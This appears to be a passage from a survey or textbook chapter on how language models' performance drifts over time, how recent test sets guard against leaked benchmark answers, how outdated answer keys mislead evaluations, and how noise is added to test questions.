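The difference was largest where the control had the most new text, so these percentages depend on the control's training text as well as on the speed of drift. But in every collection the older copy fell further behind from month to month. Its predictions worsened fastest for names and numbers, and faster for text about politics and sport than for text about lifestyle.

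Drift harmed some tasks much more than others. When the team asked models who held various government offices in 2019, accuracy fell substantially the earlier the training data ended. On a reading test about news articles from 2009, however, models whose training text ended in 2008 did as well as those whose text ended in 2009, because the prompt included the article. But supplying a text only helps if the text is current. Jiang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B agreed with present-day facts more often than with BoolQ's old answers, by 2.7 percentage points. When they added the benchmark's own passages to the prompt, the model agreed with the old answers more often, by 12.2 points.

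Yao and colleagues built the Wild-Time benchmark from five datasets of images, medical records and text. In its fixed-split protocol, a tester divides the data once by time, trains a model on the earlier part and tests it on the later part. With news headlines split at 2015, a model's accuracy at identifying the topic was 79.4% on held-out headlines from the training years and 70.4% on later ones. Accuracy at predicting a scientific paper's category from its title fell similarly, from 53.8% to 45.9%. In the streaming protocol, the tester updates the model at every time step, tests it on the next few steps and averages the results. This is closer to how a developer who retrains regularly works.

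Performance fell by 20% on average across the benchmark, and none of the 13 training methods that Yao and colleagues compared was consistently better than ordinary training. But they had selected datasets that showed a substantial drop, so 20% is not an estimate of the drop to expect elsewhere.

In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) found a smaller effect in an easier version of the paper-sorting task, which had seven categories instead of 172 and provided the abstract as well as the title. Most types of model lost 2.7 to 3.4 points of AUC on later papers. All the models used the output of RoBERTa, a language model that had already learned much of the later vocabulary in pretraining. Even the models fitted to the earliest papers therefore had some indirect access to later language.

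Holzinger and Colletti found that, among models predicting Amazon product ratings, those with the smallest errors in the training period tended to get worse fastest. The best model started with an error of 0.68 (a squared difference in stars, weighted so that each rating counts equally), and errors in its family of models rose by up to 0.128 on later reviews. Picking a model only by its score on held-out reviews from the training years would have favoured those whose errors grew fastest.

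The comment-moderation experiment used the same kind of control as *Mind the Gap*. Justen and colleagues trained simple word-based classifiers to predict which comments the newspaper's moderators had rejected. One classifier learned from comments posted before November 2019. The control learned from an equal number of comments spread over the whole period, up to June 2020. On the same test comments from the last eight months, the classifier trained on older comments reached an F1 score of 0.590 and the control reached 0.632.

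The monthly results show why a control is useful. Without one, the whole fall in the older classifier's F1 score, from 0.655 in November 2019 to 0.473 in June 2020, might be attributed to ageing. But the control's score fell about two-thirds as much, from 0.693 to 0.572, even though it had seen comments from the same months. Justen and colleagues suggest that too much of the control's training data was old, since only a third of it came from the test period. The later comments may also have been harder to judge. The gap between the two classifiers widened most in March 2020, from 0.043 to 0.117, as the pandemic began to dominate the comments.

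### Excess loss by year

Benchmarks such as Wild-Time subtract a model's score on later data from its score on data from the training period. In *Tracking Adaptation Time*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) point out that this difference also includes any increase in the difficulty of the data. They propose instead dividing the old model's accuracy on a later year's data by the accuracy of a model trained on that year. If the old model gets 72% of this year's items right and a newly trained one gets 80%, the ratio is 0.9, regardless of either model's accuracy on older items.

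Thomas and colleagues apply a similar correction to pretraining. They trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on about 8.2 billion tokens from each year of three web corpora. They then tested every model on text from every year of the same corpus. The loss L(s, t) is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model trained on year s gave to the actual next token in text from year t. The excess loss is

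ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

This is the loss of the model from year s minus the loss of a model trained on the test year. The following invented figures show how it works.

| | Loss on 2014 text | Loss on 2022 text |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on 2014 | 3.00 | 3.25 |
| Model trained on 2022 | 3.04 | 3.15 |

The 2014 model has a loss of 3.00 on 2014 text and 3.25 on 2022 text, a rise of 0.25. The 2022 model has a loss of 3.15 on 2022 text, so 0.15 of that rise comes from the 2022 text being harder to predict. The remaining 0.10 is the excess loss, ΔL(2014, 2022). It means the 2014 model's perplexity on 2022 text is about 11% higher than the 2022 model's, since e^0.10 ≈ 1.11.

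In the other direction, ΔL(2022, 2014) is 3.04 − 3.00 = 0.04. A tester who compared only the 2022 model's raw losses would find a lower loss on 2014 text (3.04) than on 2022 text (3.15), and might conclude that the model had no trouble with older text.

In all three corpora, the excess loss grew smoothly with the gap between the training year and the test year. It was also larger when the training year came before the test year than when it came after. Justen and colleagues had found the same asymmetry between four-month blocks of comments. Their classifiers lost up to 0.31 in F1 on later blocks and little or nothing on earlier ones. They suggest that this happens because later news stories build on earlier ones and keep their vocabulary. For example, an article from 2022 may well mention the financial crisis of 2008, but no article from 2014 mentions Covid-19.

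Because of this asymmetry, a test on old data overestimates how well a model will handle new data. But the excess losses probably overstate the problem for commercial models, which learn from many years of text rather than one. The models in this experiment were also very small. *Mind the Gap* reports that adding 60% more parameters lowered perplexity but did not slow the deterioration over time. That comparison stopped at 448 million parameters, so it is weak evidence about models many times larger.

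Thomas and colleagues also tested whether newer training data helps a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, which they fine-tuned to identify the type of weakness behind a software security flaw. With the same number of examples, training on only the latest year's data gave an average of 2.6 points higher accuracy on the following year's flaws than training on a sample from all earlier years. The advantage appeared in every year and at every training set size they tried.

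The result was less uniform when they continued the pretraining of their small models on scientific text. The latest year was always best for biomedical papers from PubMed, but it was best in only 12 of 18 cases for arXiv papers.

The order of the training data may matter too. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Pilchen, Fabre and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6-billion-parameter models on web snapshots arranged by date, and wrote over 7,000 questions to test whether a model connects each fact with the right period. They report that training in this order made the models' facts more up to date.

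### What changed in the web corpora

Thomas and colleagues examined three corpora, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC, whose makers filtered Common Crawl pages in different ways. The earliest pages date from 2013 and the latest from between 2022 and 2025, depending on the corpus. Over the years, the typical document became longer and its text easier to compress. The mix of parts of speech and the mix of subject areas both moved steadily away from those of 2013.

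To measure changes in meaning, the researchers converted documents into embeddings and averaged the embeddings for each year. The distance from the 2013 average grew in nearly every year. Within a single corpus, it eventually became about as large as the distance between DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC in 2013, and half as large as the distance between FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline. About a decade of drift can therefore change a corpus as much as using a different developer's filters.

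Some of this reflects changes in what Common Crawl collects rather than in how people write. The mix of subject areas changed most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl extended its coverage. A model trained on pages from 2015 and tested on pages from 2018 therefore faces different websites as well as newer text, and excess loss does not separate the two effects. A developer can still use excess loss to judge how well an old crawl prepares a model for a new one, but it is an unreliable measure of how fast English is changing.

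Text written by language models is another possible cause. Thomas and colleagues used a program to estimate how likely documents were to be machine-written. In the two corpora that extend far enough, the estimate was flat until the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and then rose sharply, as did the frequency of "delve" and three other expressions typical of machine-written text. Since the other trends began years earlier, machine-written text cannot have caused them all, though it may have accelerated them. The filters are a less likely explanation. Their average quality scores for pages barely changed in FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, and the balance of quality levels in Nemotron-CC changed substantially only in the last two years.

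### FreshBench and the limits of likelihood

In FreshBench, a benchmark that Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, one measure of temporal generalisation is how well a model predicts newly published text. Different models divide text into different tokens, so the researchers calculate the number of bits per character:

BPC = −(1/n) Σ log₂ p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of characters in the text, and the sum is over its tokens wᵢ, using the probability the model assigned to each token given the earlier ones. A lower value means the model predicted the text better.

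The figure stayed flat for new Wikipedia articles but rose for new BBC articles. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify about 500 texts from the two sources. It judged 98% of the Wikipedia texts to be about historical matters and 92% of the BBC texts to be about recent ones. One of the new Wikipedia articles, from January 2017, was called "History of India". A page's publication date is therefore a poor guide to whether its content is new, and a recent split built from new web pages may mostly test old knowledge.

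Bits per character on arXiv papers fell sharply around March 2024, so the models seemed to get better at predicting papers written after their release. Zhu and colleagues suggest that researchers had begun to write more like ChatGPT, which would have made the papers easier to predict without any improvement in the models. Bits per character cannot distinguish these possibilities without a comparison model trained on the newer text, which excess loss provides.

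A likelihood score also averages over all the words in a text, so the few that carry a new fact have little effect on it. A model could miss the winner's name in an article about an election and still score well by predicting almost every other word. *Mind the Gap* reports that letting a model keep learning from news articles as they arrived lowered its overall perplexity by only 1.25%, but the reduction was almost 40% on words that were new or had suddenly become common, such as "Novichok".

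Another limit Zhu and colleagues mention is that the calculation requires the probability of each token, which developers of closed models often do not release. They also note that fine-tuning a model on particular formats can distort its likelihoods, and that models with good likelihoods did not always do well on benchmarks of specific abilities.

For these reasons, FreshBench also has multiple-choice questions about future events, such as what range Joe Biden's approval rating would fall in on 7 June 2024. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 66% of questions from before its release. In the five two-month periods that followed, its accuracy was between 36% and 47%, with no steady decline. This pattern would fit a model that was trained on text that reported the outcomes of many earlier events and had to predict the later ones. Recalling an outcome is a different task from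 predicting one, so the drop does not measure a loss of forecasting skill.

Zhu and colleagues treat a model's release date as its cutoff because they often could not know when its training data ended. This keeps the later questions free of leaks. But the earlier group includes some events from between the end of the training data and the release, which probably makes the drop look smaller than it is.

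### Higher scores on later questions

A fixed model's score can rise or fall as the test items get more recent. Thomas and colleagues tested two OpenAI models from 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, without web access on two collections of items labelled by date. In SCIDOCA, the model reads paragraphs from scientific papers with the citations removed and has to choose the right paper for each gap. In StreamingQA, it answers questions about news articles. Both models did worse on later papers in SCIDOCA and better on later news in StreamingQA.

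The training cutoff cannot explain the trend in StreamingQA, because the articles date from 2007 to 2020, years before the models were made. Thomas and colleagues found a similar trend in a test with pictures, where two Gemma 3 models classified Reddit posts as true or fake. Scores rose substantially between 2012 and 2019, although all the posts predate the models' cutoff and every year had equal numbers of true and fake posts. Later news may be easier for a model because more was written about it online, and citation tasks may get harder as reference lists grow, but these are guesses.

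A recent split is not necessarily harder than an older one. Suppose a model's outdated knowledge lowers its score on recent questions by five points, but those questions are otherwise five points easier than the older ones. The measured generalisation gap is then zero, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the model's knowledge was up to date.

### Evaluation as forecasting

If scores depend on the date of the questions, an average over many years may be a poor guide to performance next year. Thomas and colleagues propose treating evaluation as a forecasting problem, using a model's scores on questions from earlier periods to predict its score in the next one.

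The researchers tried this with 19 open models on 12 datasets whose examples have dates. Thirteen of the models come from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 families, and the other six are Qwen3 variants that reason at length before answering. The tasks include classifying patents, matching legal citations and answering biomedical questions. They calculated each model's score on each dataset for every year or month of questions. Scores from one year earlier gave the best predictions of the next score, and the error grew steadily as the scores used got older.

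The table shows the average error of several forecasting methods, in percentage points. Exponential smoothing averages the scores, giving more weight to recent ones. Chronos-2 is a general forecasting model pretrained on many kinds of time series.

| Forecast based on | Error for the next year | Error for the next month |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all earlier scores | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Linear trend | 2.8 | 1.5 |
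| Latest score only | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Using the latest yearly score instead of the historical mean reduced the error by about a third, or roughly one percentage point. That gain is small if a tester only needs a rough estimate of a model's ability, but it can matter when comparing closely matched models. A sophisticated forecasting method improved the yearly predictions by almost nothing. It helped more with the monthly ones, probably because a single month's score is noisy.

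The gain was much larger on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems that its maintainers keep extending. Thomas and colleagues used the published results of 28 models on 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. Predictions of the next month's score were off by an average of 15.5 points when based on the historical mean and 8.5 points when based on the latest monthly score, a reduction of 45%.

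Leakage could produce such a pattern, since high scores on leaked problems would inflate the historical mean. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis, forecasting only months after each model's training cutoff and using only scores from those months to do so. The latest score still reduced the error by 39%. The remaining error may be largely due to chance. An average month has about 44 problems, so sampling error alone can give one month's score a standard deviation as high as 7.5 points.

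### Choosing a model

Choosing a model depends more on ranking the candidates correctly than on predicting their exact scores. Thomas and colleagues formed every shortlist of a given size from the 19 models, picked the model with the highest forecast score from each, and checked whether it did best in the next period. For yearly data, forecasts based on the latest score or made with Chronos-2 identified the best model more often than forecasts based on the historical mean. The first two methods also roughly halved the share of choices that fell more than two points short of the best model.

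The most severe failure of the historical mean that Thomas and colleagues found was on Wild-Time's collection of scientific papers. It ranked Llama-3.1-70B first in all 11 forecast years, although the reasoning variant of Qwen3-32B was the best of the 19 models in ten of them. Llama had done better on older papers, which kept its average higher long after Qwen had overtaken it.

With monthly data, the latest score gave better forecasts than the historical mean but led to worse choices of model. To explain this, the researchers divided each forecast error into a part shared by all 19 models and a part specific to each model. If next month's questions are unusually hard and every model scores five points lower, a forecast that misses the change will be five points too high for every model but will still rank them correctly.

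Using the latest monthly score instead of the historical mean mostly reduced the error shared across models. It reduced total error by 19.8%, but the error specific to each model by only 3.3%. Chronos-2, which uses the whole series of scores, reduced the model-specific error by 23.3% and also chose models better. One month of new questions may therefore be enough to show that the questions have become harder, but not to show which of several similar models is best.

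## Recent questions as protection against leaked answers

Testers who cannot search a model's training data for leaks can use questions that did not exist when the developer collected the data. The argument for such a recent split has four steps:

1. Somebody wrote the test item after the model's training cutoff.
2. The training data therefore did not contain the item.
3. A model that answers correctly therefore did not memorise the answer.
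4. A high score on such items therefore shows generalisation.

Each step can fail, and the ways of building a recent test set differ in which failures they prevent.

### Uncertain cutoffs

Some developers do not announce a cutoff. In *AntiLeakBench*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024) had to estimate it for three of the 12 models they tested, and for two of these they could give only a year. Even an announced cutoff may cover only pretraining. The developer can then fine-tune the model on newer text, including recent exam or contest questions, before releasing it.

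Cutoffs also change when a developer updates a model but keeps most of its name. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) lists a cutoff of October 2023 for DeepSeek-R1 and July 2024 for its update, DeepSeek-R1-0528. The release date of the exact version is a safer limit, and FreshBench used it as the cutoff.

Wu and colleagues found that some models' scores began to drop even before the cutoff. They suggest that training data has less about the last few months before the cutoff because news reports and Wikipedia pages about an event keep accumulating after it happens. Questions from just before the cutoff may therefore be nearly as new to the model as questions from just after it, so a tester who compares only those two groups will tend to underestimate the effect of leakage.

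### Old content on new pages

New pages, such as the new Wikipedia articles in FreshBench, can contain old content. Wu and colleagues point out that websites also republish exam questions and programming problems. Even a newly written problem may have semantic duplicates in the training data. In *Uncheatable Eval*, Tan, Li and Shen (2026) use a benchmark made entirely of newly published text, but accept that recency alone does not make a test set clean.

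Web search breaks the third step in a different way, because a model that can search while it answers can find a published solution to a problem that was in no model's training data. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran their models without web access. In case some commercial services retrieve documents without telling users, they also tested models with public parameters on other companies' servers, and found generally consistent trends. Search has to be off in a test for memorised answers. A tester measuring how well a finished product works may prefer to leave it on, but the score then depends partly on how easy the answers are to find.

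The fourth step works only if the new items are about as hard as the old ones, which is often untrue. Harder new items can make it look as if the old ones leaked, and easier new items can hide a real leak. Comparing models with different cutoffs on the same items helps separate the effect of difficulty from that of leakage.

### Newly published text

The simplest recent test set is a collection of new documents, used to measure how well a model predicts their text. In 2023 the developers of Skywork, a bilingual Chinese-English model, compared several models this way on new Chinese text from fields such as finance and technology.

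In the same year Yucheng Li, Frank Guerin and Chenghua Lin introduced LatestEval, which gathers recent texts, identifies key information in them and writes reading questions about it. It then removes the answers from the text, so the model being tested has to infer them from what remains. Li and his colleagues found almost no sign of memorisation in the models of the time. Texts from 2023 are old enough to be in the training data of current models, so both sets would need new material to serve their original purpose.

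Uncheatable Eval is a current example of the first approach. Its July 2026 edition contains 500 samples in each of 14 categories, including fiction, news, scientific papers and program code. Tan and colleagues first discard very short or garbled texts and near-duplicates. They then shorten each text until it fits within 3,584 tokens under eight different tokenisers (the programs that divide text into tokens), so that every model reads the same passage. Their measure is the compression rate:

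CR = 100 × B / 8n

Here n is the length of the text in bytes, and B is the number of bits needed to encode it using the model's predictions, calculated in the same way as for FreshBench's bits per character. Since a byte has eight bits, a rate of 6% means the encoded text would take up 6% of its original size. A lower rate means better prediction.

Tan and colleagues tested 80 models. Larger models generally compressed the text better, and models with lower compression rates tended to score higher on MMLU. Among the 25 models in the main comparison, Google's Gemma-4-31B had the lowest average rate, 6.00%. Its rate was 9.17% on English fiction and 3.16% on C++ code. Much of that difference must come from the rigid grammar of programming languages. But programmers also copy old code into new files, and a search for near-duplicates within the new collection cannot detect code that was already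 in a model's training data.

The results also show that a model can predict new text well without recent knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B, with a cutoff of December 2023, scored 8.01% on news from July 2026, better than the much newer Qwen3.5-9B, which scored 8.60%. The choice of training text evidently matters more to this measure than its age, at least for these two models.

### Facts that have changed

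Wu and colleagues argue that a test set is free of leaks only if the knowledge it asks about is new. They build their questions automatically from Wikidata, a public database of facts, many of which have start and end dates:

1. The program sorts the facts about each subject by date and looks for one that changed after the cutoff. For example, Lionel Messi's team changed from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami.
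2. It finds a version of the relevant Wikipedia article from after the change, and checks that the article's summary mentions both Messi and Inter Miami.
3. It fills in a template to produce the question "What sports team is Lionel Andrés Messi a member of?" and supplies the article with it.
4. For the multiple-choice version, it offers the new answer, the outdated one, an unrelated one and "Unknown".

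Three graduate students checked 100 of these questions and judged 96.7% of the answers correct. But a fact can be known before its start date. For example, Alexander Stubb won Finland's presidential election in February 2024 and took office on 1 March. Training data that ended between those dates could have included the election result, but the program would still treat his presidency as later than the model's cutoff.

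Wu and colleagues measured the effect of the cutoff by using the same method to make questions about changes before and after it. Most models did worse on questions about the later changes. GPT-4o-mini's scores, for example, were stable until its cutoff in October 2023 and then declined. In the multiple-choice version, Mistral-Nemo's share of correct answers fell from 91.0% to 85.5%, while its share of outdated answers rose from 6.4% to 13.3%.

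Each three-month interval had only about 160 questions. At that size, the difference between two intervals has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points from sampling error, so one model's drop of 5.5 points could be due to chance. Similar declines in other models make the pattern more convincing, but less so than if each model had answered different questions, because a harder batch would have lowered all the models' scores.

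Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination had inflated the scores on the earlier questions. But the model receives an article containing the answer for both early and late questions. The article agrees with what the model learned in training when the question is early, and contradicts it when the question is late. The rise in outdated answers suggests that this conflict caused part of the drop. A model that learned about Messi's move from the news also has an advantage on that question without having seen the test. The comparison is therefore better evidence about how models handle articles that contradict their training than about leaked test items.

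### Contest problems and the post-cutoff drop

Programming problems avoid this difficulty because a correct program stays correct when the news changes. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) collects problems and their publication dates from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. The model writes a Python program for each problem, and the benchmark runs it on hidden test cases. Testers can then score a model only on problems published after its training cutoff.

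GPT-4 and GPT-4o did worse on LiveCodeBench problems released after their training cutoffs, and many researchers take such a drop as a sign that earlier problems leaked. Zhang and colleagues tested this interpretation by having o4-mini rewrite 400 of the problems so that the same solutions would still work. On the rewritten problems, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear drop.

If the drop had occurred only because the later problems needed harder algorithms, it should have remained after the rewriting. It disappeared, which suggests that the models had recognised the wording of the earlier problems. This supports the usual interpretation of the original drop, but also means that a tester can make the drop disappear without removing anything from the training data.

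Zhang and colleagues found the same contrast using questions based on scientific papers. They had o4-mini write 1,643 multi-step reasoning questions based on mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025. Eight models were on average 2.2 percentage points more accurate on questions from after their cutoffs, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 3.8. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the models' results as independent although the models answered the same questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that later papers may contain more trivial results, which would make the questions easier.

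They then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of 400 of the papers. The three models they tested were 0.7 to 2.3 points less accurate on questions from papers that came out after their cutoffs. Three other models, which answered similar questions from an earlier collection of mathematics papers, lost 3.5 to 5.3 points.

A final experiment used OLMo-2-7B, whose training data is public. The researchers chose 40 papers from that data and produced one question of each kind about every paper. For each question, they estimated which of 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, had most influenced the model's answer. The paper the question was about ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions, but for only 17.5% of the questions written by o4-mini. The percentages are rough because there were only 40 papers, but the difference is very large.

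Given these results, a drop in scores on questions published after a model's training cutoff is evidence of leakage if the questions were copied from public sources and the later ones are no harder. The absence of a drop is only weak evidence that a test set is clean, especially if a language model wrote the questions, and Zhang and colleagues explicitly decline to draw that conclusion.

LiveCodeBench no longer protects well against leakage in new models. As of July 2026, its latest public release ended with problems from April 2025 (systems-analysis.ru, 2026). Many models released in 2026 probably have training data that extends past that month, so the release contains no problems published after their training cutoff. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) extends the benchmark to other programming languages, but this does not in itself make the problems newer.

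The problems have also become too easy for the best models. On Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) leaderboard, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 43.4%. By September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.5%, and the tenth-placed model was less than three points behind. With about 1,000 problems, sampling error alone gives each score a standard deviation of about one point, so the benchmark barely separates the leading models. Vals AI has stopped running it on new models.

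### Fresh papers and the Rugged Score

ArxivRoll is a benchmark designed to expire. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, plan to build a new edition every six months from recent papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before formal publication. They keep the questions secret until they have tested the models, then publish them and mark them as expired. A program makes three kinds of multiple-choice question from passages in the papers:

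- **Sequencing:** The model chooses the correct order for a set of shuffled sentences.
- **Cloze:** The model chooses which of the removed sentences belongs in each gap.
- **Prediction:** The model chooses the sentence that comes next.

Choosing different passages from the same papers makes little difference to scores. When Liang and colleagues generated the computer science questions 32 times, the standard deviation of Llama-3-8B's score was below one percentage point for each kind of question.

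The researchers measure how much public benchmarks overestimate a model with what they call the Rugged Score. For one pair of benchmarks in the same field, with a score of P on the public one and Q on the private one, the calculation is

2(P − Q) / (P + Q)

A model with 60% on the public benchmark and 30% on the private one gets 2 × 30 / 90 = 0.67. Liang and colleagues average this over all the pairs, then add a similar term for benchmarks that have no partner in the same field. The total can exceed 1, so it is not the fraction of the public score that is false. A second Rugged Score measures how unevenly a model performs across the private benchmarks, as a sign that its developer concentrated on some fields.

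The table compares the first Rugged Score of six models with their accuracy on the sequencing questions, which have four options each.

| Model | Sequencing accuracy across eight fields (%) | Rugged Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.3–34.0 | 0.48 |
| Phi-2 | 22.8–24.8 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2-7B | 25.7–28.3 | 0.69 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.3–10.4 | 1.14 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.4–6.7 | 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17.8–22.1 | 1.41 |

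Liang and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks overestimate the Qwen and Phi models most, but the scoring method may explain some of these models' low scores. Phi-3-mini got about 5% of the sequencing questions right, while random guessing would get about 25%, so it was probably giving answers that the scoring program couldn't read. The researchers allowed only 50 tokens for each answer and required an exact match, so a model that began by explaining its reasoning could run out of tokens before answering. This would also explain why Qwen3-14B scored about 5% when the smaller Qwen3-8B scored about 29%.

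Unreadable answers lower the private score and so raise the Rugged Score. If half of the correct answers in the earlier example were unreadable, the private score would fall from 30% to 15% and the Rugged Score would rise from 0.67 to 1.2, with no change in leakage. Liang and colleagues report the Rugged Score for 14 models, and all five with a value above 1 were below chance on sequencing in every field. The ranking may therefore reflect the models' answer formats as much as any cheating. Even with readable answers, the measure would count any difference in difficulty between the public and private questions as overestimation.

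Keeping the questions secret doesn't guarantee that their source is new to the model either. The main results come from the 2024b edition, which was built from 2024 papers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the highest average on sequencing, has a cutoff of January 2025 according to Zhang and colleagues. Its training data could therefore have contained the papers, and a model that had memorised a paper could reproduce the order of its sentences. The result doesn't show that this happened, because the commercial models answered only about 40 questions in each field, which makes their scores uncertain.

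### The cost of replacing questions

*LiveBench*, which Colin White, Samuel Dooley and colleagues introduced in 2024, covers mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, instruction following and data analysis. Its questions come from recent sources such as mathematics competitions and news articles, and a program scores the answers without human or AI judges. The published version replaced "contamination-free" in the original title with "contamination-limited", a more accurate description of any recent test set.

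*LiveBench*'s maintainers originally promised new questions every month. According to the *LiveBench* documentation in Inspect Evals, a public collection of ready-made tests, all the questions are replaced every six months and the newest are published after a delay. The delay makes leaks less likely but prevents outsiders from checking those questions while they are in use.

New questions can contain new mistakes. According to the project page, LiveBench (2024), the maintainers withdrew a reasoning task in June 2024 because ambiguous parsing of the answers had produced misleading results. Automatic construction, as in AntiLeakBench and ArxivRoll, reduces the work, but the questions still need checking. A person reading a few dozen answers would probably notice a problem like ArxivRoll's below-chance scores.

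Replacing the questions also makes scores from different editions hard to compare. Suppose one model gets 70% on the spring edition and its successor gets 72% on the autumn edition. If the autumn questions are five points harder, the successor is about seven points better, but readers cannot tell this from the two scores alone.

A leaderboard that ignores the problem can be badly misleading. In August 2026, AnotherWrapper's *LiveBench* (2026) ranking put o3-mini first with 84.6%, ahead of the much newer GPT-5.5 with 80.7% and Claude Fable 5 with 78.3%. But on LiveCodeBench, Vals AI found Fable 5 more than 18 points ahead of o3-mini. AnotherWrapper most likely combined scores from different editions of LiveBench, or from different parts of it.

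The best remedy is to run older models again on each new edition. This costs money and becomes impossible when a developer withdraws a model. Zhang and colleagues found that two models from the original LiveCodeBench comparison were no longer available. Designers can also repeat some questions across editions to detect changes in difficulty, but the repeated questions are the most likely to leak.

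### Outdated answer keys

A benchmark that nobody renews can have the opposite fault and mark correct answers as wrong. Jiang and colleagues, who checked the time-sensitive questions in five factual benchmarks, measure this in three ways. In their definitions, y is the answer in the benchmark's key, y* is the current answer and ŷ is the model's answer. All three measures are shares of the time-sensitive questions:

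- **Dataset Drift Score:** the share for which y ≠ y*, so the key is outdated.
- **Evaluation Misleading Rate:** the share for which ŷ = y* but ŷ ≠ y, so the model gives the current answer and is marked wrong.
- **Temporal Alignment Gap:** the share for which ŷ = y*, minus the share for which ŷ = y.

| Benchmark | Drift score (%) | Misleading rate for GPT-4o-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 37.1 | 19.9 |
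| BoolQ | 63.8 | 17.1 |
| Natural Questions | 24.2 | 24.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 36.9 | 23.1 |
| SelfAware | 28.3 | 22.1 |

The Temporal Alignment Gap was positive in 70% of the combinations of model and benchmark, which means that the share of answers matching current facts was usually larger than the share matching the answer key. Questions with unchanged answers add equally to both shares and cancel out. The gap therefore equals the misleading rate minus the share of questions on which the model gets credit for an outdated answer. It can be near zero even when many current answers are marked wrong and many outdated ones are marked right.

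For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, the misleading rate was 14.4% and the gap was 2.7 points. If both figures describe the same answers, the model gained credit for outdated answers on about 11.8% of the questions. These figures also cast doubt on BoolQ's high drift score. BoolQ has only yes-or-no questions, so when the right answer has changed, any definite reply must match either the old answer or the new one. The two shares should then add up to 63.8%, but they come to about 26%. Either the model often failed to give a definite reply, or the automatic comparison wrongly counted many answers as different.

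An anonymous reviewer of Jiang and colleagues' paper objected that time-sensitive questions are a small part of these benchmarks, so outdated answers affect only 0.8% of all questions in TriviaQA and 8.8% in BoolQ. The researchers replied that the errors can occur only among time-sensitive questions and should be measured there. Which figure matters depends on how the benchmark is used. If the reviewer's figures for the share of time-sensitive questions are right, GPT-4o-mini loses about 0.4 points of its overall score on TriviaQA and 4.5 points on TruthfulQA by giving current answers, before subtracting any credit for outdated answers. The TriviaQA loss hardly matters, but 4.5 points on TruthfulQA could change the order of two similar models.

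Looking up current answers automatically is fairly cheap. Jiang and colleagues put the cost at $49.53 for the 798 time-sensitive items in Natural Questions, or about six cents each. The search makes mistakes, so maintainers would still need people to check the results, and they would have to repeat the work as facts change.

### New questions about values

Tests of a model's values can't rely on recent facts, but their questions also leak and can become so easy that every model passes. *Raising the Bar* (2025), by Han Jiang, Xiaoyuan Yi and colleagues, introduces GETA to address these problems. GETA tests models for social bias, toxicity and unethical behaviour with questions that a language model writes during the test.

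GETA is based on adaptive testing. An ordinary adaptive test estimates a person's ability, picks a question of suitable difficulty from a fixed pool, and revises the estimate after each answer. GETA replaces the pool with a question generator, which writes harder questions if a model has given no harmful answers so far. The designers use the results to train the generator further. They report that GETA's results matched the models' behaviour on unseen questions, both from the same source and from different ones, more closely than other methods' results did.

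Generating questions during the test makes exact copies in the training data unlikely, whatever the model's cutoff. Semantic duplicates can still occur, because the generator learned from existing questions. Because each model answers different questions, comparisons between models depend on GETA's estimates of their difficulty.

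## How noise is added to a test set and scored

New questions can help show whether a model depends on leaked answers, but benchmark questions of any date are usually well spelled and clearly worded. Real users make typos, leave out words and paste in irrelevant text. A noise-augmented split contains altered versions of clean test items, and the difference between a model's scores on the two versions measures how much such noise matters.

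### Noise in the input

Researchers also use "noise" for wrong answers in a benchmark's key, such as the outdated ones in SelfAware. Input noise changes only the question.

"Noise" can also mean random variation in scores. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) compared the last 30 versions saved while training models with one billion parameters. Accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points. A one-point difference between two models on misspelled questions may therefore be due to random variation rather than the spelling.

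An adversarial attack also alters the input, but the attacker looks for the alteration that most harms one particular model. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, describes attacks that use a translation model's internal calculations to find the most damaging word to replace. The result shows how badly a hostile user could make that model fail. The designers of a noisy split choose alterations without targeting any one model, so the split is closer to a test of ordinary mistakes.

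### Kinds of noise

The table shows one invented question with several kinds of noise. The answer is always £8.

| Kind of noise | Question |
|---|---|
| None | A shop sells pens at 3 for £2. How much do 12 pens cost? |
| Character errors | A shop sells pens at 3 for £2. How mcuh do 12 pens coat? |
| Word substitution | A store sells pens at 3 for £2. How much do 12 pens cost? |
| Rewording | What would you pay for 12 pens at a shop that charges £2 for every 3? |
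| Formatting | """""A shop sells pens at 3 for £2. How much do 12 pens cost?""""" |
| Non-native features | Shop sell pens at 3 for £2. How much cost 12 pens? |
| Irrelevant sentence | A shop sells pens at 3 for £2. It also sells rulers at £1 each. How much do 12 pens cost? |

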